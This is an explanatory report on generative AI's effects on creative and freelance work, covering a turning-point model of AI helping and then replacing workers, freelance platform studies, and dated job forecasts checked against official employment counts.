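*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) presents a model in which AI first helps the workers in an occupation and then replaces them. Let *a* be the share of the tasks in a job that AI can complete, from 0 to 1. As *a* rises, the time and effort a worker needs for each job falls from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But more clients also do the work themselves with AI, so the potential market, *S*(*a*), shrinks.

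There are *n* identical workers, each deciding how many jobs to take on. The more jobs they do in total, the lower the price:

price = S(a) − b × (total jobs)

Here b is a constant that sets how quickly the price falls. Each worker takes on jobs until one more would push down the price of the others by as much as it brings in. (Economists call this Cournot competition.) Solving for all the workers at once gives:

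jobs per worker = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [(n + 1)b]

profit per worker = b × (jobs per worker)²

Both depend on the top line of the first formula. When AI improves slightly, the saving in effort raises that line at the rate *c*, and the loss of clients lowers it at the rate at which the market shrinks. Workers gain as long as the saving is larger. The turning point, *a*\*, is where the two are equal:

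S′(a\*) = −c

S′(a), the slope of the market, is negative because the market shrinks. Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, as they hear from one another and companies build specialised software. If the loss starts smaller than *c* and ends larger, there is exactly one turning point, and workers past it lose from every further improvement.

This invented example has four workers, *b* = 1, and a market of S(*a*) = 100 − 80*a*². Without AI, a job takes $40 worth of effort. The slope of S is −160*a*, which equals −40 when *a* = 0.25.

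| Share of tasks AI can do | Price | Jobs per worker | Earnings per worker | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $52 | 12 | $624 | $144 |
| 25% | $43 | 13 | $559 | $169 |
| 50% | $32 | 12 | $384 | $144 |
| 75% | $19 | 9 | $171 | $81 |
| 100% | $4 | 4 | $16 | $16 |

The price per job falls from the start because each job takes less effort and there are fewer clients. In this example, earnings also fall while profit is still rising, because workers do slightly more jobs for much less money and effort per job. With other numbers, earnings could rise at first, but in the model they must fall after the turning point. This complicates any test, because freelance platforms record what people earn but not how much effort they saved.

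### Translators and web developers

Under the model, one release can have opposite effects on two occupations. Qiao and colleagues reasoned that ChatGPT could do most of a typical translation but only parts of a web project, such as checking code or looking up a function, so translators would be past their turning point and web developers would not yet have reached theirs.

One study used work histories from a large freelance platform to track translators and web developers before ChatGPT's release (May to October 2022) and after it (January to October 2023). It matched both groups with similar freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT was of little use. Translators took on 9.0% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less, while web developers took on 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

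The directions of the estimated effects are more trustworthy than their sizes. When Qiao and colleagues matched the groups by another method, translators' earnings fell by only about 15% and developers' rose by 23%. One reason the estimates are unstable is that developers had no web job in about four months out of five. The researchers used the logarithm of earnings, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have first added a small amount, such as $1. Going from no earnings to a $1,500 job then counts as an enormous proportional increase. If the share of months with such a job rose by seven percentage points, the estimated rise in earnings would be 67%, or about 130% if earnings were measured in cents.

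The choice of construction design as the comparison group is a bigger concern. Qiao and colleagues applied the same test to eleven more occupations, and ten of the thirteen did better than construction designers after ChatGPT came out. Photographers had the largest gain in jobs, about 24%, but a chatbot can hardly have helped them more than it helped programmers. A simpler explanation is that construction design was doing badly for unrelated reasons, which would make every other occupation look better. In that case, web developers may not have gained at all, and Demirci's finding that posts for coding fell would be less puzzling. The losses among translators and writers would also be larger than reported.

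Qiao and colleagues also looked at what happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the model, an occupation can go from gaining work to losing it, but never back. None went back, but this test was easy to pass because only three occupations had lost work after the first release. If the second effect had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have lost work again one time in eight. Four others, including financial planning and contract law, switched from gaining to losing, as the model allows, but the second effect was too small to distinguish from zero in two of them, and the evidence was weak in the other two.

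Forecasters cannot use the model to predict when an occupation will suffer because, as Qiao and colleagues admit, nobody knows how to measure *a* or locate the turning point. But according to the model, an occupation that AI is about to replace looks the same before the turning point as one that AI will go on helping, so good news about an occupation should not be reassuring.

### Looking for the effect of later releases

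Two studies from 2026 cover the period after March 2025. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each type of work by how much of it a language model could speed up, rather than choosing an exposed group. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed work, translation, won 7.0% fewer contracts than those in unexposed work. From April 2025, the gap was 9.6%.

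Siddiq and Zhang separated out their last four quarters, which happen to begin in April 2025, a week after OpenAI released the new image generator. Their exposure score is also about text. It rates photography at almost zero and music production as completely unexposed, even though Suno and Udio were generating full songs. If such tools took work from the comparison group, the true effect of AI was larger than 9.6%.

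*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of job that clients posted on Upwork in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Graphic, editorial and presentation design fell by 0.14 percentage points to 10.5% of all posts. Art and illustration fell by the same amount, which was about a ninth of its much smaller 2025 share. Video and animation rose by 1.4 points to 10%, in a year when Veo 3, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0 all came out.

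These figures are weak evidence against a sudden collapse in design work. The first half of 2025 includes three months when the new image generator was already available. The figures are also shares, and the total number of posts on Upwork had been falling since 2023, so a type of work could gain share while losing jobs. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers can prosper together, and they call their findings descriptive.

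Such figures can be ambiguous, as they are for software. Web development lost 2.0 points, the largest drop of any category, just as coding agents became reliable. This could be the turning point that Qiao's model predicts. But mobile development had the largest gain, 2.3 points, so clients may just have moved from websites to apps.

Isolating the effect of the March 2025 release would be difficult even with complete data. Google had offered developers similar features two weeks earlier, and OpenAI let free users in gradually, so the tool had no single arrival date. Clients had been using image generators for almost three years, so designers' work was already changing. Demirci and colleagues needed eight months of data to measure ChatGPT's effect, but in the eight months after 25 March 2025, companies also released Veo 3, Nano Banana, Sora 2 and Claude Opus 4.5. By then it was hard to find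 any online work unaffected by AI to use as a comparison.

Comparing tasks within the same field is probably the best way to tell whether a new release caused a change in the market. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. After an earlier image generator came out, illustrators who did not rely on AI uploaded significantly less. Comic artists were less affected because the generator could not keep characters and style consistent from panel to panel. GPT-4o and Nano Banana were much better at this. If comic artists' uploads fell in 2025 while illustrators' held steady, that would be good evidence that the new models caused the fall. A similar study of Upwork could compare jobs for posters with lettering, which DALL-E 3 usually got wrong, with jobs for pictures without words, which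 it already drew well.

### Who lost and who gained

Clients on Upwork have become more sensitive to price. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well different parts of a freelancer's profile predict the number of contracts they win. In the work most exposed to AI, education, experience and reviews lost 7.8% of their importance compared with unexposed work, while the hourly rate gained 1.1%. Contracts also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. Clients may believe that anyone can produce acceptable work with AI, and so choose the lowest price. Sellers on the stock-image site could not compete on price because the site charged the same for every picture. Extra supply there reduced the chance that any given image would sell.

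Illustrators on Pixiv faced direct competition from AI content and also lost viewers' attention. Those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators exposed to this competition began to avoid tags popular for AI content and to spread their work over more fictional worlds.

Small commissions seem to have declined most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding by Teutloff and colleagues that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. A client can do a short job in a few minutes with a chatbot, but a long one usually involves decisions and corrections that somebody still has to make. In interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one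 in 15 minutes at most. Of the eleven freelancers in design and media, ten used AI tools and seven said that AI was replacing human work.

The new demand is for larger projects, which might combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Chin and colleagues found that clients offered budgets about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs of the same type in the same month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours. Because the comparison is between different projects, it doesn't show that adding AI to a job makes a client pay more for it. It suggests that a freelancer who made a living designing logos cannot easily switch to the new work.

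The evidence is mixed on whether skill protects workers. Hui and colleagues found that a strong record was no protection and that top freelancers may have lost more than others. Among the translators Qiao studied, those with more experience lost about 14% of their jobs and the rest about 4%, although people with plenty of work also had more to lose. Teutloff found the opposite for work that AI assists without replacing, such as programming machine-learning systems, where demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. On the stock-image site, the average quality of pictures made without AI rose slightly, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones.

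These findings are consistent with each other if the value of experience depends on how much of the job AI can do. Clients have little reason to pay extra for a translator with ten years' experience when AI can do nearly all of a translation. But if AI can do only part of a project, someone still has to judge and connect the pieces, and a skilled person is better at that. A freelancer's experience could then become more valuable for a while and later lose most of its value as AI does more of the job.

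### Weeks or years

Some effects appeared quickly. Qiao and colleagues found that translators took on 7% fewer jobs than the comparison group in January 2023, the second month after ChatGPT's release and the first in the study. By September the gap was about 13%. Qiao and colleagues suggest it grew because clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. Artists began to withdraw from the stock-image site before any AI pictures went on sale there.

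But the decline kept growing for years. Siddiq and Zhang's estimates imply that contracts in the most exposed work were about 6% below the comparison group on average up to March 2025, and 9.6% below it in the following year. The gap was largest towards the end of the data, more than three years after ChatGPT came out.

The slower, later part of the effect could have come from clients learning to use the original tools, better models, or software companies building AI into products that clients already had. Event studies are poor at separating these causes because they work best in the first weeks or months after a release, before anything else has happened. In these markets, the effect was smallest during that period.

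## Forecasts of creative jobs, checked against events

Event studies measure losses only after they happen, but art schools, unions and people choosing a career need estimates in advance. Researchers, consultants and the US government have published dated forecasts for creative work since 2013. Official data can test only part of these forecasts so far, because detailed US job counts come out a year after the period they cover. The latest counts, published in May 2026, cover May 2025, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator.

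### When creative work looked safe

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 US occupations within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. A statistical model then estimated a probability for every occupation from nine measures of the dexterity, creativity and social skill it requires. The estimates were 8.2% for graphic designers, 7.4% for musicians and singers, 4.2% for fine artists and illustrators, and 1.5% for animators.

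Erdil's criticism of Frey and Osborne's work applies better to its treatment of creativity than to the rest. They thought that, with enough data, computers could learn almost any task outside a few bottlenecks. They counted creativity as a bottleneck because someone would have to define what makes a joke or a painting good clearly enough to program it. Image generators avoided that problem by learning from examples.

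The probabilities are hard to score. The 8.2% is the chance that a computer could do all of a graphic designer's tasks, so half of all designers could lose their work without contradicting it. The forecast's second decade also doesn't end until 2033.

In *Creativity vs. Robots*, a more reassuring report for the British innovation charity Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) found that 86% of US workers in highly creative jobs, and 87% of those in the UK, faced little or no risk of automation. But this was not independent evidence. They took the risk scores from the 2013 paper, whose model had used creativity as a sign that a job was hard to automate, and identified creative jobs from the same government database, so those jobs were almost bound to look safe.

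A decade after the first paper, Frey and Osborne accepted in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that AI could do creative work that recombines existing ideas. They thought it might write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*. They predicted tougher competition rather than fewer jobs, and compared generative AI to Uber. Satellite navigation let people work as drivers without knowing a city's streets, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber arrived.

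This forecast has done better. The stock-image site gained artists after it admitted AI pictures, while artists who did not use AI lost sales, and Upwork's clients moved towards cheaper freelancers. But Frey and Osborne also wrongly suspected that language models were already close to their limits. This mistake matters because they knew that making work easier could be a step towards fully automating it. For example, the first electric street lamps had individual switches, so almost anyone could do a lamplighter's job, but demand for lamplighters collapsed once substations controlled the lamps. Frey and Osborne did not expect generative AI to cause a similar shift soon, because they thought that would take new breakthroughs.

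### The executives' forecast for 2026

*Future Unscripted* (2024), by the consulting firm CVL Economics, forecast that AI would disrupt about 203,800 jobs by 2026, the earliest target date among the forecasts here. In November and December 2023, the firm asked 300 executives and managers in US entertainment what share of jobs they expected AI to consolidate or replace. It then combined their answers with estimates of which tasks AI could affect.

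| Industry | US jobs in 2023 | Disrupted by 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Gaming | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Animation Guild, a union, and the Concept Art Association were among the groups that commissioned the study. According to the trade site NAB Amplify, the groups planned to use it in contract negotiations, so a large number would have helped them.

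The word "disrupted" makes the forecast almost impossible to check. CVL Economics counts a job as disrupted if AI affects enough of its tasks for an employer to merge, replace or eliminate it, and warns that the 204,000 jobs it counts will not necessarily all be lost. Official statistics do not count merged jobs. The forecast also leaves out freelancers, whom the firm considered especially vulnerable.

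One result suggests that the managers' answers were unreliable even about the present. Three quarters said that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, although only a quarter of the businesses had an AI programme in place. Staff may have been using AI informally, but some managers may also have named AI as a reason for cuts they were making anyway.

The respondents were somewhat too cautious about the technology. Only 47% expected AI to be effective within three years at producing 3D models and realistic sound for films and games. By May 2025, about halfway through that period, Veo 3 could generate video clips with speech and sound effects, though a film requires more than short clips.

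### Income at risk by 2028

CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, commissioned the consultancy PMP Strategy to forecast creators' income. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) reported that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. PMP Strategy estimated how much AI-generated material the market would absorb and how much of creators' income that material would displace (*Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual*).

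Most of the predicted damage is still to come. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in the Music* (2024) forecasts that music creators will lose €10 billion over five years, €4 billion of it in 2028 and an average of €1.5 billion in each of the first four years.

The forecast will be hard to score even in 2028, because PMP Strategy measures losses against a world without generative AI. If a composer's income would have grown from €100 to €130 in that world, a 24% loss leaves about €99, and the composer's accounts would show almost no change. PMP Strategy also assumed "current conditions", and CISAC used the forecast to call for stronger protection of creators' rights. If governments act, or if more AI companies sign licensing deals like Suno's with Warner Music, a smaller loss would not prove the forecast wrong.

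The forecast is more believable for music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for uses such as adverts and videos, than for songs on streaming services. PMP Strategy expected AI-generated tracks to take around 60% of the libraries' revenue. A company that needs thirty seconds of cheerful piano can accept any suitable track, much like a buyer of stock images. Deezer's figures show very little genuine listening to AI songs.

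CVL Economics' 8.4% for music is a share of payroll jobs at American recording businesses, while CISAC's 24% is a share of creators' income worldwide, so the two figures do not contradict each other. A songwriter's lost royalties would count only toward CISAC's figure.

### The government's projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year projections for each occupation have been much less dramatic. For graphic designers, it projected growth of 3% from 2022 to 2032, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, and later 2% from 2024 to 2034. In August 2026, it projected a fall of 1.7% by 2035, as Wagedex's *Art Directors* shows.

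*The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the bureau considers whether there is enough evidence about the direction and size of AI's effect before drawing conclusions. This is a sensible rule for official statistics, but it means the projections will usually respond to a sudden change after it has begun.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 57,100 special effects artists and animators in 2024, including the self-employed, and projected 900 more by 2034. Its next projection started from 51,900 in 2025, a drop of 5,200, though some of that may come from changes in the data. The bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators* now projects almost no change by 2035 and says that AI "may dampen demand".

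Creative jobs can be projected to decline for reasons other than AI. Before the current generators existed, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected arts and design jobs to shrink by 4% between 2019 and 2029. The Big Game Hunter's *Occupational Outlook Handbook Arts and Design Occupations* reproduces the bureau's explanation that many of these workers were in declining industries such as publishing and manufacturing.

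### What happened to designers

Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) compiles payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adobe sells AI tools to designers, but the figures are the government's. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the number of graphic designers on US payrolls fell 7.7%, from 214,260 to 197,830, while total employment rose 0.8%. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that a group of 18 occupations the bureau considers exposed to AI shrank by only 0.2%.

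This is a large fall, and the bureau had projected a rise. But nearly all of that year came before GPT-4o's image generator, so the March 2025 jump cannot explain much of the fall. Earlier image generators and ordinary cuts in marketing budgets may have contributed. Job titles have also changed. Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* points out that the bureau counts designers of apps and websites separately, and that those categories are growing.

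Pay does not appear to have collapsed. The median graphic designer's wage rose 2.7%, close to the 2.9% that Wagedex's *Which US Occupations Had the Biggest Wage Changes in 2025?* gives for the typical occupation. However, a median can hide job losses among the lowest paid. If five designers earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, the median is $60,000. If the lowest-paid designer loses their job, the median rises to $65,000 without anyone getting a raise. CVL Economics expected entry-level jobs to go first, which would push the median up in this way.

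The wage data also leave out self-employed people, who make up 63% of special effects artists and animators. Payroll jobs in that occupation fell by about 1,300 between 2024 and 2025, while the bureau's total including the self-employed fell by 5,200. If both figures are right, three quarters of the loss was among the self-employed, which would fit the evidence from freelance markets. But the figures come from different programmes, and CVL Economics warns that the main household survey covering self-employed people is too small for detailed analysis.

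Surveys of illustrators, musicians and animators can reach freelancers, but those who have lost work have more reason to reply. For example, 100 of 1,000 illustrators might have lost commissions to AI. If 30% of those 100 reply and only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 30 replies from illustrators who lost work and 90 from those who did not. The estimated share would be 25%, although the true share is 10%. People who have already left the profession may not receive the survey, which lowers the estimate. Respondents also cannot always tell why a client stopped hiring them.

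Companies know more about their own decisions, but their announcements are not neutral evidence either, because an employer can choose an explanation that reassures investors or avoids a dispute with a union. CVL Economics lists Riot Games, Pixar and Universal Music Group among the companies that announced layoffs in early 2024. According to a Bloomberg headline it cites, Riot cut 530 jobs and said it had lost focus.

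### The entertainment slump

Film and television jobs were already disappearing for other reasons. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, and production stopped for much of the year. CVL Economics reports that US companies ordered fewer new films and series than they had during the pandemic shutdown. Traditional television was in decline, and studios had not found a business model to replace it.

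Most of animators' job losses also came too early for AI video to have caused them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 26,460 special effects artists and animators on payrolls in May 2020. The careers page *Special Effects Artists and Animators* gives 21,280, apparently for May 2024, and the count for May 2025 was 19,970. About 80% of the fall therefore came before Runway released Gen-3 in mid-2024, although studios may have put off hiring because they expected better tools.

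The fall of 1,310 jobs in the final year is too small to interpret because it could be mostly sampling error. In 2020 the count had a standard error of 5.4%, which would be about 1,100 jobs at the 2025 level.

A better test would compare occupations within the industry. When studios order fewer productions, caterers and camera crews lose work along with animators, whereas AI should mainly reduce work for people whose tasks it can do. If productions recover and animators' jobs do not, AI becomes a more likely explanation.

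### From capability to jobs

A forecaster could predict exactly what a tool will be able to do and still be wrong about employment, partly because the output may not be good enough to use. MIT's projection that AI will succeed at most text tasks by 2030 is little help in predicting whether a studio will accept a generated scene, which one inconsistent face can ruin. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* reports that several executives did not yet consider AI output good enough to cause meaningful disruption.

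Laws and contracts can delay the use of a tool after it becomes good enough. The 2023 writers' and actors' strikes were partly about AI, and the settlements favoured the strikers. Copyright disputes make producers wary of generators such as Seedance 2.0. Frey and Osborne noted that white-collar workers have more political influence than the factory workers whom robots replaced, so white-collar workers may be better able to resist automation.

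Clients also have to want the result. Some will refuse AI pictures for ethical reasons or to protect their reputation, and others will accept AI for a rough draft but not for a book cover. In CVL Economics' survey, 57% of respondents said employees had raised ethical concerns.

Finally, demand can grow as prices fall. Suppose AI reduces the work needed for each picture to a fraction *w* of what it was, and the price falls in proportion. The total amount of human work, compared with before, is:

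total work = w^(1 − e)

Here *e* is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If AI halves the work per picture (*w* = 0.5) and *e* is 1, clients buy twice as many pictures and illustrators have as much work as before. If *e* is 0.5, total work falls by 29%. If *e* is 1.5, it rises by 41%. A correct forecast about the tool is therefore consistent with either a loss or a gain in jobs.

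Frey and Osborne think demand for entertainment will not grow much, because people have limited time to watch it. Demand for commercial pictures may be less limited, since a shop could use a different picture in every advert. Overall sales on the stock-image site did grow.

### Nothing or 20%

Thresholds also make it hard to give a forecast as a single number. Suppose an image tool is not yet good enough for the clients of a certain kind of illustrator. Each year there is a 30% chance that it becomes good enough, and if it does, 20% of commissions disappear. The chance that the tool is still not good enough after three years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that those commissions have disappeared is about 66%.

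| After | Chance the tool has become acceptable | Average loss | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 6% | 0% or 20% |
| 2 years | 51% | 10% | 0% or 20% |
| 3 years | 66% | 13% | 0% or 20% |

The average loss after three years is 13%, but no single outcome produces a 13% loss. An agency with enough work for ten illustrators would need ten if the tool failed and eight if it succeeded. If it planned for the average and kept nine, it would have one too few or one too many.

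The average also depends heavily on the yearly chance, which nobody can estimate precisely. If that chance is 15% instead of 30%, the average loss after three years is 8%; at 50%, it is 17.5%. In each case, the agency has to prepare for the same two outcomes.

Averages are more useful for forecasting losses across a whole economy than at the agency, but only if the thresholds are independent. With 100 equally large kinds of creative work, each facing the same odds independently, about 66 would lose a fifth of their commissions, and the total loss would almost certainly be between 11% and 15%. But one new model can become acceptable for many kinds of work at once. GPT-4o's image generator improved lettering, editing and complicated scenes in a single release, so posters, diagrams and comics may not have been separate risks. The more closely the thresholds are linked, the less useful an average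 is for the whole economy, as with the agency.

Scenarios suit this situation because a planner can prepare for each outcome and decide in advance which signs would suggest it is coming. The agency could keep ten illustrators for now, hire replacements on one-year contracts when someone leaves, and stop replacing people if a warning sign appears.

A good sign can change the odds a great deal. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of the years in which the tool becomes acceptable, early enough to act on, and in 20% of other years. The starting chance is 30%, so after the sign appears the chance for that year is:

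(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

If the sign does not appear, the chance falls to about 10%. A sign that appeared equally often in both kinds of year would leave the chance at 30%, however alarming the sign looked.

### Which signs to watch

The most direct sign is the share of generated pictures that clients would accept without changes. An agency can keep twenty ordinary briefs from past jobs, run them on every major release, and ask people who commission such work to judge the pictures. It should also count the attempts and the time spent correcting them. If acceptance rises from 20% to 40% over two releases, the agency has some warning even though most pictures still fail.

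The freelance studies and Qiao's turning-point model suggest that prices and the number of small jobs are likely to change before total employment does. For an illustrator, a decline in quick jobs is therefore a better warning sign than annual income, which one large project can keep steady.

Access and legal permission deserve separate attention because a tool that was already good enough can spread quickly when a company cuts its price, a studio signs a licensing deal or a union agrees to rules for using AI.

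Scores for how "exposed" an occupation is to AI are a weaker guide. TechInformed explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories show where AI can help with or complete more tasks, not which jobs will disappear. AI that takes on more of a designer's tasks could make the designer more productive or unnecessary. Official job counts measure losses, but if the bureau keeps to its usual schedule, its detailed count for May 2026 won't appear until spring 2027. An agency that waits for it will see the market as it was before ChatGPT Images 2.5, Suno v6 and Claude Opus 5.5.
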